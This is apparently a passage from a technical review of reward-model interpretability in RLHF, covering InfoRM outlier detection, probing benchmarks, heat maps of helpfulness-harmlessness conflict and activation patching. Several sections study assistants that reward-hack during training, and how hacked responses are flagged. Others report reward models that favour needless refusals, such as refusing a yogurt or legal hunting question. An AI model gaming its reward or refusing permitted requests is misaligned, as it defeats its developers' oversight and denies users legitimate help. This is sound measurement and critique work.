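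The test also measures only how unusual a response is, and a response much better than anything the assistant used to write would also be unusual. The link between outliers and bad responses comes from GPT-4's labels and is shown only in plots, without counts of the hacked responses the test misses or the good ones it flags.

### Penalising the distance

There is better evidence from an experiment that changed the training. Miao and colleagues subtracted a multiple of D from the score during reinforcement learning:

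adjusted score = r − γD

With their preferred γ of 0.1, response A in the example would lose 0.1 points and response B would lose 0.5. If large distances were unrelated to bad responses, this penalty should not improve the assistant.

The distance penalty helped, most clearly on prompts about harmlessness. For Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 compared assistants trained with InfoRM against one trained with an ordinary reward model and the usual penalty for straying from the original assistant. The InfoRM assistant won 29.7% of comparisons and lost 37.8% without the distance penalty, and won 33.9% and lost 27.1% with it. The distance penalty made less difference on general instructions, where the Llama2-7B assistant trained with it won 28.6% of comparisons against the one trained without it and lost 27.6%.

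The assistants trained with the penalty also had a very low outlier share, but this is weak evidence that they hacked less. The penalty directly discourages large distances, so it would probably have lowered the outlier share even if the responses had not improved, a problem that GPT-4's comparisons do not have.

Miao and colleagues also used the outlier share to decide when to stop training an assistant that was learning from an ordinary reward model. That assistant did better than one trained to the end and one trained with the usual penalty. Here, InfoRM was used to monitor another reward model. A distance in InfoRM's latent space can show that a response is unusual, but it cannot explain why the other model gave that response a high score.

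### Outliers in an ordinary reward model

Miao and colleagues did not find this pattern in the hidden states of an ordinary reward model. The map of those states was more scattered than InfoRM's, and its outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. The researchers conclude that the pattern is unique to InfoRM and that the distance penalty and the outlier share should be used only with that model.

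Most reward models have no such bottleneck, so a cluster of outliers on a UMAP or t-SNE map of their hidden states is not, by itself, a sign of reward hacking.

It is less clear that an ordinary model's hidden states contain no usable sign of hacking. The comparison is one pair of t-SNE maps without any numbers, and t-SNE is poor at finding isolated outliers. Mahalanobis distance might do better, but it is harder to calculate for an ordinary model. Each hidden state has 4,096 entries, so inverting the covariance matrix requires at least 4,097 responses, and estimating it reliably takes many more. One could instead use a stabilised estimate of the matrix, or train a probe to distinguish hacked responses from others.

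In their energy-loss paper, Miao and colleagues used InfoRM's maps to evaluate a different method. Energy loss is the sum of the absolute values of a hidden state's entries before a layer, minus the same sum after it. If a layer turns (3, −2, 1) into (2, −1, 1), the sum falls from 6 to 4 and the energy loss is 2. The researchers found that energy loss in the final layer rises during reinforcement learning, and most for hacked responses. They then penalised the increase and used a t-SNE map of InfoRM's latent space to show that the resulting assistant produced fewer outliers.

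These energy measurements come from the assistant, not the reward model. They describe how the assistant changes as it learns to get high scores, but they cannot show what the scores depend on. The map adds some support for the new method, since training did not penalise distance in InfoRM's latent space. But the map is evidence of less hacking only if outliers still indicate hacking in an assistant trained this way. GPT-4's labels, which the paper also reports, are more direct evidence.

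### Probes for six qualities

*Probing Preference Representations* tests whether hidden states contain information about particular qualities. Its benchmark, MRMBench, covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each quality, the researchers freeze the reward model and train a linear probe on the last token's final hidden state. They use about 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses for training and about 1,000 others for testing. The easy version has two labels, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version adds one in between.

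The best model in the main results, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, averaged 79.6% accuracy on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one. On the hard version, it scored 87.3% for harmlessness but only 51.5% for correctness. No reward model ranked near the top for every quality.

Some of the higher accuracies may be weak evidence about the hidden states. Five of the eleven reward models in the main results scored exactly 90.9% on the easy version of complexity, and two of those five, built on different language models, also both scored 74.5% on correctness. With about 1,000 test responses, such exact matches are unlikely to be coincidences. These probes probably gave every response the most common label. If 90.9% of the responses are labelled "basic", a probe can reach 90.9% without using the hidden state, so each accuracy should be compared with the share of the most common label.

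Even a probe that clearly beats this baseline shows only that the hidden state contains the information. If verbosity were recorded in an entry that adds nothing to the score, like the third entry in the first section's example, a probe could still predict verbosity perfectly. Language models represent many properties of a text before any preference training, and a reward model may have kept those representations.

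If a probe on the final hidden state has direction v and the reward direction is w, moving the hidden state one unit along v changes the score by w · v. If the result is zero, moving along v does not change the score. A large result is harder to interpret, because a probe for verbosity may have learned a direction that mixes verbosity with a correlated property such as accuracy.

The researchers show that probe accuracy can predict how useful a reward model is. They trained ten reward models, using two language models and five amounts of preference data, and then trained an assistant with each. For every quality, the correlation between probe accuracy and the assistant's win rate was above 0.8. More training data could have improved both, which would produce a correlation even if the probed information did not affect the score. But the amount of data cannot fully explain the result, because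 overall win rates had a correlation of 0.89 with MRMBench and only 0.34 with RewardBench in the same kind of comparison.

### Closeness to typical examples, or to a topic

The paper's second method is the distance plot mentioned in the first section. For each quality, the researchers group labelled responses and average the hidden states in each group to get its centroid. They then measure the Euclidean distance from a new response's hidden state to every centroid. They take a short distance to the harmlessness centroids as a sign that the score relies on harmlessness.

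This does not follow, because the distance counts movement in every direction and the score counts only movement along w.

Short distances may also reflect topic. In one of the paper's examples, the question "How to make a pipe bomb?" lies close to the harmlessness centroids. These come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety, while the centroids for the other five qualities come from HelpSteer, a dataset of general requests. The question may be close to the harmlessness centroids just because it resembles the prompts in the safety dataset. To test this, one could pair the question in turn with a refusal, instructions and a cake recipe. If all three pairs were about equally close to the harmlessness centroids, the distance would mainly reflect the prompt.

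The more ordinary hidden states vary between prompts, the more strongly topic dominates a map of them. Suppose the average hidden states for different prompts have a total variance of 900, and responses to the same prompt have a total variance of 100 around their average. Two responses are then typically about 14 apart if they answer the same prompt and about 45 apart if they answer different prompts. A response's nearest neighbours will therefore mostly be answers to the same or similar prompts.

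The example also shows why we need a scale to interpret the distance between chosen and rejected responses. A distance of 14 is small compared with the distance between prompts but typical for two responses to one prompt. Its effect on the score also depends on w. If w has length 0.1, a distance of 14 can change the score by at most 1.4.

Topic is less likely to explain the outliers in InfoRM, because its maps compare responses from before and after reinforcement learning on the same datasets. The bottleneck also discourages the model from storing the topic, which does little to distinguish the two responses in a preference pair because they share a prompt.

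### Responses far from every centroid

Some responses in *Probing Preference Representations* were far from the centroids of all six qualities. The researchers say it is uncertain what the reward model relies on in such cases and suggest trusting its score less. To test this, they trained an assistant while skipping every response whose nearest centroid was more than 140 units away. It reached a win rate of 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% for skipping the same number of responses at random. Each win rate comes from a single training run.

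The random comparison makes it unlikely that the gain came just from training on fewer responses. With a threshold of 100 units, the method discarded nearly half the responses and the gain was much smaller.

However, the six qualities seem to contribute little to the gain. The win rate was 63.5% with two centroids per quality, such as one for harmful and one for harmless responses, and 63.0% with only one, which averages over all the labels. Ordinary training reached 57.4%. A single centroid contains no information about which responses are harmful or helpful, so the method probably works by detecting responses unlike those in the two datasets.

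That makes it similar to InfoRM's outlier test, except that it used the hidden states of an ordinary reward model. The two results are compatible if distance in an ordinary model doesn't reliably show whether a particular response is hacked, but scores for distant responses are still less reliable on average. Filtering can then improve training even if many of the discarded responses were good.

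## Heat maps of conflict between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness

A heat map of conflict between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness has three cells, one for each pair of criteria. Only the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is well supported by evidence. On risky prompts, the more helpful of two responses is the less harmless one about half the time or more. Evidence on helpfulness and truthfulness is thin, and almost none exists on truthfulness and harmlessness. The colours also depend on which quantity researchers plot, because different quantities can give opposite impressions of the same responses.

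### What a cell can measure

The most familiar quantity is the correlation of scores. If response i scores a_i on one criterion and b_i on another, and ā and b̄ are the averages, then

correlation = Σ (a_i − ā)(b_i − b̄) / √( Σ (a_i − ā)² × Σ (b_i − b̄)² )

It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for unrelated scores.

The conflict share instead counts response pairs. Two criteria conflict over responses A and B to the same prompt if

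(a_A − a_B) × (b_A − b_B) < 0

and the conflict share is the number of such pairs divided by the number of pairs compared. Unrelated criteria conflict in 50% of pairs, so the neutral colour on this scale belongs at 50%, not at 0. If there are no ties, Kendall's τ for the same pairs is 1 − 2 × conflict share.

The last quantity comes from inside the model. If u and v are the directions in the hidden state that stand for the two criteria, then

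cosine = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose a model scores two responses to a benign prompt and two to a hazardous one:

| Prompt | Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | A | 8 | 9 |
| Benign | B | 6 | 8 |
| Hazardous | C | 4 | 1 |
| Hazardous | D | 1 | 3 |

The correlation over all four responses is 0.79, mainly because both responses to the benign prompt score well on both criteria and both responses to the hazardous prompt score badly. On a heat map, this would look like strong agreement. For the benign prompt, A is better than B on both criteria, but for the hazardous prompt, C is more helpful and D is more harmless, so the conflict share is 50%. Subtracting each prompt's average from its scores before calculating the correlation lowers it to −0.50. The within-prompt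 figures are the relevant ones for a reward model because it is trained only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

These scores do not determine the cosine at all. If u = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1), the hidden states (8.5, −0.5), (7, −1), (2.5, 1.5) and (2, −1) produce exactly the scores in the table, and the cosine is 0. Other directions and hidden states would produce the same scores with any cosine between −1 and 1. The link between the two quantities is

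correlation = uᵀΣv / √( uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv )

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. The correlation equals the cosine if the hidden states vary equally in every direction, but real ones do not. Two criteria with perpendicular directions can therefore have strongly correlated scores.

### How often labels conflict

*Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts conflicts in two datasets that label each response pair on several criteria. A pair counts as a conflict if any two criteria favour different responses. BeaverTails has questions about unsafe topics, with labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. HelpSteer has general requests, with ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

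With K unrelated criteria, the chance of at least one conflict is 1 − 2^(1−K), which gives a baseline for each figure:

| Dataset | Criteria | Pairs with a conflict | If the criteria were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 2 | 53.8% | 50% |
| HelpSteer | 3 | 11.9% | 75% |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 15.9% | 87.5% |
| HelpSteer | 5 | 17.9% | 93.8% |

In BeaverTails, helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in 54% of pairs, which is close to the rate that unrelated labels would produce. Knowing which response is more helpful is therefore almost no use in predicting which is more harmless. Li and colleagues describe the figure as a sign of strong conflict, but strongly opposed criteria would conflict in far more pairs.

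An average near 50% can also come from two very different groups of prompts. If the criteria conflicted in 10% of pairs on half the prompts and in 98% on the other half, the overall share would be 54%. Separate heat maps for different kinds of prompt would show this difference, although estimates from small groups are imprecise. With 200 pairs, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

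The rise in HelpSteer from 11.9% to 17.9% does not show that the added criteria are more contentious. A response pair that already contains a conflict still contains one when another criterion is added, so adding criteria cannot lower the count. In a heat map with one cell for each combination of two criteria, three criteria give three cells. Every conflict then sets one criterion against the other two and affects two of those cells, so the average cell is 11.9% × 2/3, or about 8%. With five criteria, a conflict sets either one against four or two against three, which affects four or six of the ten cells, so the average cell is between 7% and 11%. That range includes 8%, so the average conflict between two criteria may not have changed.

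An 8% conflict share is surprisingly low. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers disagreed with each other about 27% of the time when judging the same thing. If a different person had labelled each HelpSteer criterion, ordinary disagreement alone might have produced more than 8% conflict. HelpSteer's pairs may be easier to judge, and the percentages could also depend on how Li and colleagues treated equal ratings when converting HelpSteer's ratings into pair labels. Another likely reason is that the ratings of different criteria influence each other.

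### How a halo effect hides conflict

In psychology, the halo effect is the tendency to let an overall impression influence ratings of particular qualities. An annotator who likes a response may rate it as more accurate, more helpful and safer than it is.

Suppose someone asks for help with something dangerous. Working instructions deserve 8 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, and a refusal deserves 3 and 9. The annotator's overall impression is 3 for the instructions and 8 for the refusal, and each rating is 40% the deserved value and 60% the overall impression:

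| Response | Deserved helpfulness | Deserved harmlessness | Rated helpfulness | Rated harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 8 | 2 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Refusal | 3 | 9 | 6.0 | 8.4 |

The refusal now has the higher rating on both criteria, so the conflict has disappeared from the data. A model trained on such ratings would learn to rate refusals as helpful, and a heat map of its scores would show agreement between the two criteria.

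Ratings on two criteria can be highly correlated without a halo effect, because some qualities do go together. An answer to a factual question, for example, is usually more helpful if it is correct. One could separate the two explanations by changing a quality that has no bearing on the criterion being rated. Jiang and colleagues' rude rewrites would work well, because inserting "the hell" into a question makes it less polite but no less accurate. If raters gave the rude version lower ratings for truthfulness, they would be showing a halo effect. The same test would work on models that rate responses, which could also show the effect.

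### Two reward models that rank responses in opposite orders

Separate reward models for each criterion avoid some of this problem, because no single annotator's impression influences both scores. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) measured how often such models rank the same two responses in the same order. They scored responses from a Llama 2 assistant before training it towards any of the criteria. The helpfulness and harmlessness models were both versions of GPT-2, each trained on one part of HH-RLHF.

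The paper gives the share of pairs on which the models agree. Subtracting it from 100% gives the conflict share, assuming no ties:

| Prompts | Criteria | Conflict share | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 74.0% | −0.65 |
| BeaverTails | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 73.9% | −0.66 |
| BeaverTails | Humor, helpfulness | 64.4% | −0.43 |
| HH-RLHF | Humor, helpfulness | 61.7% | −0.35 |

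Here helpfulness and harmlessness are clearly opposed. For BeaverTails, the conflict share is 20 points higher than the share Li and colleagues found in the dataset's labels. The responses are different, so the two figures need not match, but part of the gap probably comes from errors in the harmlessness model. On HH-RLHF, Lee and colleagues found that this model rewarded refusals to answer harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. A different harmlessness model penalised the same refusals. If a model scores every refusal as harmless and every full answer as risky, its scores will conflict with helpfulness even on harmless prompts.

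Refusing is not the correct response to every BeaverTails prompt, although Lee and colleagues consider the dataset a cleaner test on the grounds that its prompts are harmful and refusing is correct. One of their examples from the dataset asks which animals a person can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, their trained assistant lists deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it adds advice to check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses. Hunting with a licence is legal in many places, and the answer given with equal weights seems at least as responsible as the refusal.

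The criteria's names can mislead in other ways. According to Lee and colleagues, the humor model, a classifier, favours brief, casual replies over long explanations, so its conflict with helpfulness may be largely about length.

It is also unclear from the paper's description whether both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. If some pairs contain responses to different prompts, the figures partly compare harmless questions with dangerous ones, as the pooled correlation did in the worked example.

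### Training on one criterion and testing the others

An older measure defines conflict by what happens during training. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hummer*, first train a reward model on a whole preference dataset and record its accuracy on each criterion. They then make one copy of the model per criterion, train each copy further on that criterion alone, and measure how much accuracy it loses on the others. Their score, Alignment Dimension Conflict, is the average squared loss:

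ADC = (1/n) Σ_i [ Σ_(s≠i) min(0, u_i,s − u_s)² / (n − 1) ]

where n is the number of criteria, u_s is the original accuracy on criterion s, and u_i,s is the accuracy on s after further training on criterion i. If training on helpfulness costs 10 points of accuracy on harmlessness, and training on harmlessness costs 8 points on helpfulness, the ADC is (100 + 64)/2 = 82.

The score was 85.0 for HH-RLHF and 67.2 for UltraFeedback, whose four criteria do not include harmlessness. For the new dataset, Hummer, it was 11.0, or 14.4 without a sampling method that Wu and colleagues designed to balance the criteria. Squaring exaggerates the differences. If the losses are in percentage points, the square roots give typical losses of 9.2 points for HH-RLHF, 8.2 for UltraFeedback and 3.8 for Hummer without the sampling method.

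Wu and colleagues reduced conflict partly by choosing different criteria. GPT-4 named 37 qualities in a sample of 400 response pairs from UltraFeedback and then merged them into six: accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity. Harmlessness isn't among them, so Hummer cannot show how to reconcile it with helpfulness. The method also assigned each pair only to the criterion on which the two responses differed most, so the data don't record whether another criterion favoured the other response.

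ADC's advantage is that it measures the effect of training. For example, the reward model for HH-RLHF at first preferred a harmful response to a safe one in 46.2% of test pairs designed to elicit harmful answers. Further training on helpfulness raised this rate by 6.2 points, and further training on harmlessness lowered it by 22.5. But a model can also lose accuracy on a criterion just because it is no longer being trained on it, which is known as forgetting. A control that trained each copy further on unrelated data would help separate forgetting from conflict. Training on harmlessness can also reduce accuracy on helpfulness by a different amount than the reverse, so a heat map of these losses needs both halves of the table, whereas a heat map of correlations needs only one.

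### Cosines inside Skywork and ArmoRM

Nadaf compared directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity inside two reward models. The cosines between them ranged from 0.534 to 0.917 in Skywork and from 0.341 to 0.954 in ArmoRM. None of the six pairs in either model counted as perpendicular or in conflict.

To find a criterion's direction, the library takes pairs in which one response is better on that criterion, subtracts the worse response's final hidden state from the better one's, and averages the differences:

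d = average of (h_better − h_worse), rescaled to length 1

For ArmoRM, the library can also compare the weight lists of the individual score heads, but Nadaf does not state which method produced the published range. The method affects what the range means, because a weight list shows how the model calculates a rating, while an average difference shows how better and worse responses happen to differ.

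A response that is better on one criterion is often also clearer, more relevant and better written. This shared component would raise every cosine. Suppose each average difference is the sum of a shared part of length 2 and a part of length 1 that belongs only to that criterion. If the separate parts are at right angles to each other and to the shared part, the cosine between two criteria is 4/5, or 0.8. If the two separate parts point in opposite directions but remain at right angles to the shared part, the cosine is still (4 − 1)/(4 + 1), or 0.6. That is within Skywork's range, so the published cosines do not rule out a direct conflict between the criteria's separate parts.

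Nadaf's other results are weak evidence for such a component. Confidence and hedging are near-opposites, but the confidence direction had a cosine of 0.261 with Skywork's reward direction, and the hedging direction had a cosine of 0.245. If the two directions were opposite, one cosine would be negative. The confident and hedging examples may both have been better responses than those they were compared with.

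To remove the shared component, it would be better to estimate it from separate data, such as pairs of responses that are equal on all four criteria but differ in general quality, than to subtract the average of the four directions from each. Subtracting the average would make the four remainders add up to zero. If they had equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine would then be −1/3, whatever the responses were like.

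The library's classification also has gaps. It labels two directions aligned if their cosine is above 0.5, orthogonal if between −0.2 and 0.2, and in conflict if below −0.3, and it classifies any other value by its sign. ArmoRM's lowest value, 0.341, is therefore labelled "aligned" despite being below the 0.5 threshold. Cosines of 0.19 and 0.21 would get different labels, "orthogonal" and "aligned", so a continuous colour scale is safer than three categories.

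Even a cosine above 0.5 would allow many conflicts. Two directions with a cosine of exactly 0.5 are 60 degrees apart. If the differences between responses pointed equally in all directions, scores along those two directions would conflict in 60/180 of comparisons, or one in three.

In a model with a single reward direction w, each criterion's direction relative to w also matters. For example, the directions (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, so a heat map would show strong agreement between the two criteria. But if w = (0, 1), moving the hidden state along the first direction raises the score, while moving it along the second lowers it.

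### Truthfulness and the empty cell

None of the datasets in these studies labels helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness on the same responses:

| Dataset | Helpfulness | Truthfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Yes | No | Yes, on separate pairs |
| BeaverTails | Yes | No | Yes |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Yes | No | Yes |
| UltraFeedback | Yes | Yes | No |
| HelpSteer | Yes | Partly, as "correctness" | No |

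HelpSteer's correctness only partly matches truthfulness because, as Li and colleagues describe it, it combines factual accuracy with relevance. An accurate answer to the wrong question could get a low rating.

Lee and colleagues come closest to directly comparing helpfulness and truthfulness, using summaries of Reddit posts. One model scored how good a summary was, and another checked whether it added anything the post did not support. Ouyang and colleagues' instructions also treat avoiding unsupported details as part of truthfulness. The conflict share was 56.4%, with a rank correlation of −0.19. When the summary model was replaced with OpenAssistant DeBERTa v2, the general reward model from earlier sections, the share was 56.2%. Both shares are close to the 50% expected of unrelated scores. With the general model, changing the weights on the two criteria barely changed the trained assistant's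 summaries. But a summary can be unsupported by its source without being false, and the result may not apply to other kinds of question.

None of this fills the cell for truthfulness and harmlessness, though the two can clearly conflict. If someone asks how to make a weapon, instructions with an error that makes them fail are less truthful than accurate ones but also less dangerous. Refusals could make the two criteria seem to agree on dangerous prompts. A refusal contains almost no factual claims, so a rater who looks only for false statements will score it high on truthfulness, and it is also harmless.

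The other two cells could narrow down the missing one, but only if they came from the same response pairs. With two-way labels and no ties, helpfulness must conflict with either truthfulness or harmlessness on any pair where those two conflict with each other. If helpfulness conflicted with harmlessness in 54% of pairs and with truthfulness in 10%, truthfulness and harmlessness would conflict in 44% to 64% of pairs. Taking one figure from BeaverTails and the other from UltraFeedback gives no such limits, because the prompts and responses are different.

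ArmoRM can rate any response on helpfulness, truthfulness and safety, so one could use it to draw a heat map with a cell for each pair of criteria. No reviewed study seems to have published such a heat map. It would be hard to interpret because ArmoRM learned truthfulness from UltraFeedback and safety from BeaverTails, so the cell for truthfulness and safety would depend on how well each head works on responses unlike those it learned from.

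Because most of ArmoRM's heads correlate with its verbosity head, they may also correlate with each other. Suppose the truthfulness and safety ratings have a correlation of 0.6 with each other and 0.7 with verbosity. The correlation that remains after accounting for verbosity is

(0.6 − 0.7 × 0.7) / √( (1 − 0.7²) × (1 − 0.7²) ) = 0.22

Most of the apparent agreement would then reflect length. Anyone drawing this heat map would need to state whether it uses the raw ratings or those from which ArmoRM has subtracted verbosity.

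### Whose interests conflict

A conflict share does not show whose interests are at stake. Askell and colleagues distinguish conflicts within one person's interests from conflicts between people, and the two call for different solutions. If honest feedback hurts a writer's feelings, the writer can decide which matters more, and a kinder but equally honest response may satisfy both criteria. If someone asks for help stalking a former partner, the requester cannot settle the conflict on the partner's behalf.

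Both cases can appear in the same cell. To separate them, annotators could record who would be harmed (the user, another person or nobody), and researchers could draw one heat map for each category. None of the datasets above seems to have been used this way.

Disagreement between annotators can look like conflict between criteria. Suppose one annotator thinks response A is both more helpful and more harmless than response B, and another thinks the opposite. Neither sees any conflict between the criteria. But if a dataset takes its helpfulness label from the first annotator and its harmlessness label from the second, the pair will count as a conflict. Having the same person label both criteria avoids this but makes a halo effect more likely. The best design would have several people each label every criterion, so that researchers could compare the conflict within each person's labels with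 the disagreement between people.

Conflict also depends on which responses the dataset contains. Li and colleagues had an assistant write new responses meant to be better than both originals on every criterion, then trained it to prefer them. They report average gains of 2.1 in the helpfulness reward and 3.0 in the harmlessness reward on BeaverTails. If those rewards are accurate, many of the original conflicts were avoidable, and a heat map of better responses would have shown fewer conflicts.

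### Dropping the pairs that conflict

A developer who sees a high conflict share might be tempted to delete the conflicting pairs before training. Experiments disagree about whether this helps.

Li and colleagues trained assistants on equal-sized datasets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs were conflicts. More conflicts led to lower rewards on both criteria. One method trains a separate assistant for each criterion and averages their weights. With 90% conflicts, it produced an assistant little better than an untrained one. But with fewer conflicts, developers could vary the balance between the criteria less. Li and colleagues do not recommend deleting the conflicting pairs, because there are too many of them.

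They explain the harm by arguing that the losses for two conflicting criteria are exact opposites. This is not quite right. Suppose helpfulness favours response A and has a weight of 0.7, while harmlessness favours B and has a weight of 0.3. If p is the probability that the model gives to A being preferred, the combined loss is

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.7. The two criteria pull in opposite directions, but they settle on a probability that reflects their weights. A conflicting pair can therefore teach a model how to balance the criteria, which a pair without conflict cannot do.

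*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses which response pairs to label, and on which criterion, to make the best use of a budget of 1,800 labels. When the method left out every conflicting pair and spent the same budget on other pairs, the average reward fell in all nine combinations of three assistants and three datasets. The loss was largest for two of the assistants on PKU-SafeRLHF, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness, and smaller on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer.

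Part of the reason is that an assistant cannot agree with two criteria that conflict. If one criterion gives response A an 80% chance of being better and another gives it 20%, any single probability will be at least 30 points away from one of them, so at least one of the labels should change the assistant. On a pair without conflict, the assistant may already agree with every criterion, and the labels would teach it little.

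As a result, conflicts made up 50–60% of the pairs the method selected on PKU-SafeRLHF, 29–44% on UltraFeedback and 58–80% on HelpSteer. The HelpSteer figure is several times the 17.9% that Li and colleagues found with the same five criteria. Besides selecting for disagreement, Vu and colleagues used reward models instead of human labels and counted a pair as a conflict even if the scores differed only slightly.

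The results are less contradictory than they seem. Vu and colleagues tested conflicts selected as likely to be informative and trained with a method designed to combine opposing criteria. Li and colleagues varied the overall proportion of conflicts and combined the criteria in simpler ways. Whether conflicts help or harm may depend on whether the training method can handle them.

An important weakness in the evidence against deletion is that the reward models that labelled the pairs also graded the trained assistants. If an assistant had learned a reward model's error, such as a preference for needless refusals, that would have counted as an improvement. Vu and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare responses, but they report the effect of leaving out conflicts only as average reward. It is still unknown whether people would prefer the assistant trained with the conflicts.

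## Intervening on the model's internals to test what the pictures suggest

Replacing part of a reward model's computation and scoring the response again shows whether the score depends on that part. A picture of the unaltered model cannot show this. Researchers using such interventions have reported that the layers that contribute most to a score are not the ones it depends on, and that helpfulness and harmlessness compete for the same neurons, though both findings come from experiments with important weaknesses.

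### One preference pair, step by step

Suppose someone asks about mixing bleach and ammonia, and annotators chose "Mixing them is dangerous" over "Mixing them is harmless". A reward model scores the two responses 2.0 and −2.0, a gap of 4.0. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Activation patching tests whether the gap depends on, say, the MLP in layer 12:

1. Run the model on both responses and save that MLP's output at every token.
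2. Run the model on the chosen response again, but replace the MLP's output with the one saved from the rejected response.
3. Let the later layers run as usual and read the new score.

If the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected response scores −2.0, the gap is 4.0 points. NoisingKeeps the run on the chosen response but replaces a component's output with its output from the rejected response. If the score falls from 2.0 to −1.0, the patch has removed 3.0 points, or 75% of the gap. Denoising puts the component's output from the chosen response into the run on the rejected response. If that raises the score only from −2.0 to −1.6, it has closed 10% of the gap.

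The two versions can disagree because components can back each other up. Suppose that two components both carry the information that the mixture is dangerous:

| What a high score requires | Noising one component | Denoising one component |
|---|---|---|
| Either component | No change | Score rises all the way |
| Both components | Score falls all the way | No change |

A component that has no effect under noising may therefore still matter.

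Ablation can be done with a single response. It replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average output over many texts, and measures how the score changes.

These methods support causal claims because the text, the model's weights and everything computed before layer 12 are the same in both runs of the chosen response, so only the replaced output can explain the fall in the score. Two responses on a UMAP plot, by contrast, may differ in thousands of ways, any of which could explain a difference in score. The experiment shows that this response's score depended on that MLP's output, but not what the output represents or whether other responses' scores depend on it too.

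### States the model never produces

An intervention can also put the model into a state that never occurs when it runs normally. If a neuron's value is always between 3 and 5, setting it to zero gives the later layers an input they never received in training. A large change in the score may then reflect their response to the unfamiliar input rather than the neuron's usual role. Wiegreffe and Pinter raised a similar objection to overwriting attention weights.

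Patching uses values the model does produce, but it can combine them in ways the model never would. In the example, the hidden state at the last word would contain the starting representation of "dangerous" and an MLP output computed for "harmless". Longer responses make this worse, because the 40th token might be "ammonia" in one response and a comma in the other.

Nadaf's library checks for this using the Mahalanobis distance between a patched output and the outputs of normal runs. It flags distances above 2 and treats a flagged patch as suspicious if it also changes the score by at least a tenth of the gap. The threshold of 2 seems far too low, because an output with 4,096 entries would typically have a distance of about 64 even in a normal run. The check would therefore flag nearly everything unless the software rescales the distance. The patching results below do not use the check.

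### Large contributions and small effects

With the model's final rescaling step written out, the split of a score into contributions from the layers is

r = b + (1/s) × [ w · e + Σ (w · a_l + w · m_l) ]

where e is the last token's starting representation, a_l and m_l are what attention and the MLP add to it in layer l, and s is the factor by which the rescaling step shrinks the hidden state. The split is exact for any one response. But s differs between responses, so folding it into w, as Nadaf does, is exact only if w is adjusted for each response.

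Nadaf calculated contributions for 200 pairs on each of three criteria: helpfulness, safety and correctness. The last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of the 200 pairs for every criterion, in both Skywork and ArmoRM. Patching is much slower, at about 30 minutes per pair compared with 10 seconds for the contributions, and Nadaf patched only one pair per criterion. For each pair, he replaced the output of each of the 64 components (attention and the MLP in 32 layers) in turn and compared the size of the effect with the size of the contribution. If large contributions went with large effects, the rank correlations would be close to 1:

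| Criterion | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the helpfulness pair in Skywork, the last three MLPs had the largest contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points), but replacing them had almost no effect. Replacing the first two MLPs (30.31 and 11.53) and the first attention step (6.09) had the largest effects. On the correctness pair, attention in layers 9 to 14 had the largest effects.

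Nadaf's explanation is that the model can make up for the loss of a late MLP through parallel paths, but cannot recover from damage to an early layer. This cannot be right for the last MLP, because only the rescaling step and the score head follow it, so no later layer could make up for a change. If the last MLP accounts for 5.60 points of the gap between two responses, replacing its output at the last token should change the score by roughly that much.

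The near-zero effect may instead come from how the library handles responses of different lengths. It copies outputs position by position and stops at the end of the shorter response. The last MLP can affect the score only through the last token, and that token is never patched if the chosen response is longer. The MLP's measured effect would then be zero whatever it contributes. Aligning the two responses at their last tokens would avoid this.

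The effect of the first MLP looks suspicious for a different reason. The average score gap between responses in Skywork's helpfulness pairs was 6.4 points. Replacing the starting representations and every component's output would turn one response's computation into the other's, so the score would change by exactly the gap. Unless this pair had an unusually large gap, replacing the output of one MLP changed the score almost five times as much as replacing everything would have, which suggests that the replacement created a state the model never produces on its own.

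The two measures also cover different tokens. A component's contribution includes only what it adds at the last token, while a patch replaces its output at many tokens, and later attention steps can use those outputs. This difference alone could easily give an early layer a small contribution but a large effect when patched.

The comparison therefore rests on three pairs, a questionable patching method and a preprint by a single author. These results are not good evidence that reward models depend mainly on their early layers, though the size of a contribution still does not establish the size of an effect.

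Some interventions add no evidence because they repeat an earlier measurement. Nadaf also added multiples of six concept directions, such as confidence and agreement, to the hidden state and found that Skywork's score rose linearly. By default, the library adds them after the final layer. Adding α times a direction v there changes the score by α × (w · v), apart from the rescaling, so a straight line is guaranteed. Its slope should also be proportional to the cosine between v and w, so measuring the slope amounts to measuring the cosine again. The published numbers fit this: for all six concepts, the slope is between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine.

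Contributions also cannot show whether two criteria use the same computations, because each contributor is a whole attention step or MLP. In Skywork, any two criteria shared at least nine of their ten largest contributors, and in ArmoRM they shared six to eight, but two criteria could still use different neurons inside the same MLP.

### Fifty-four small models

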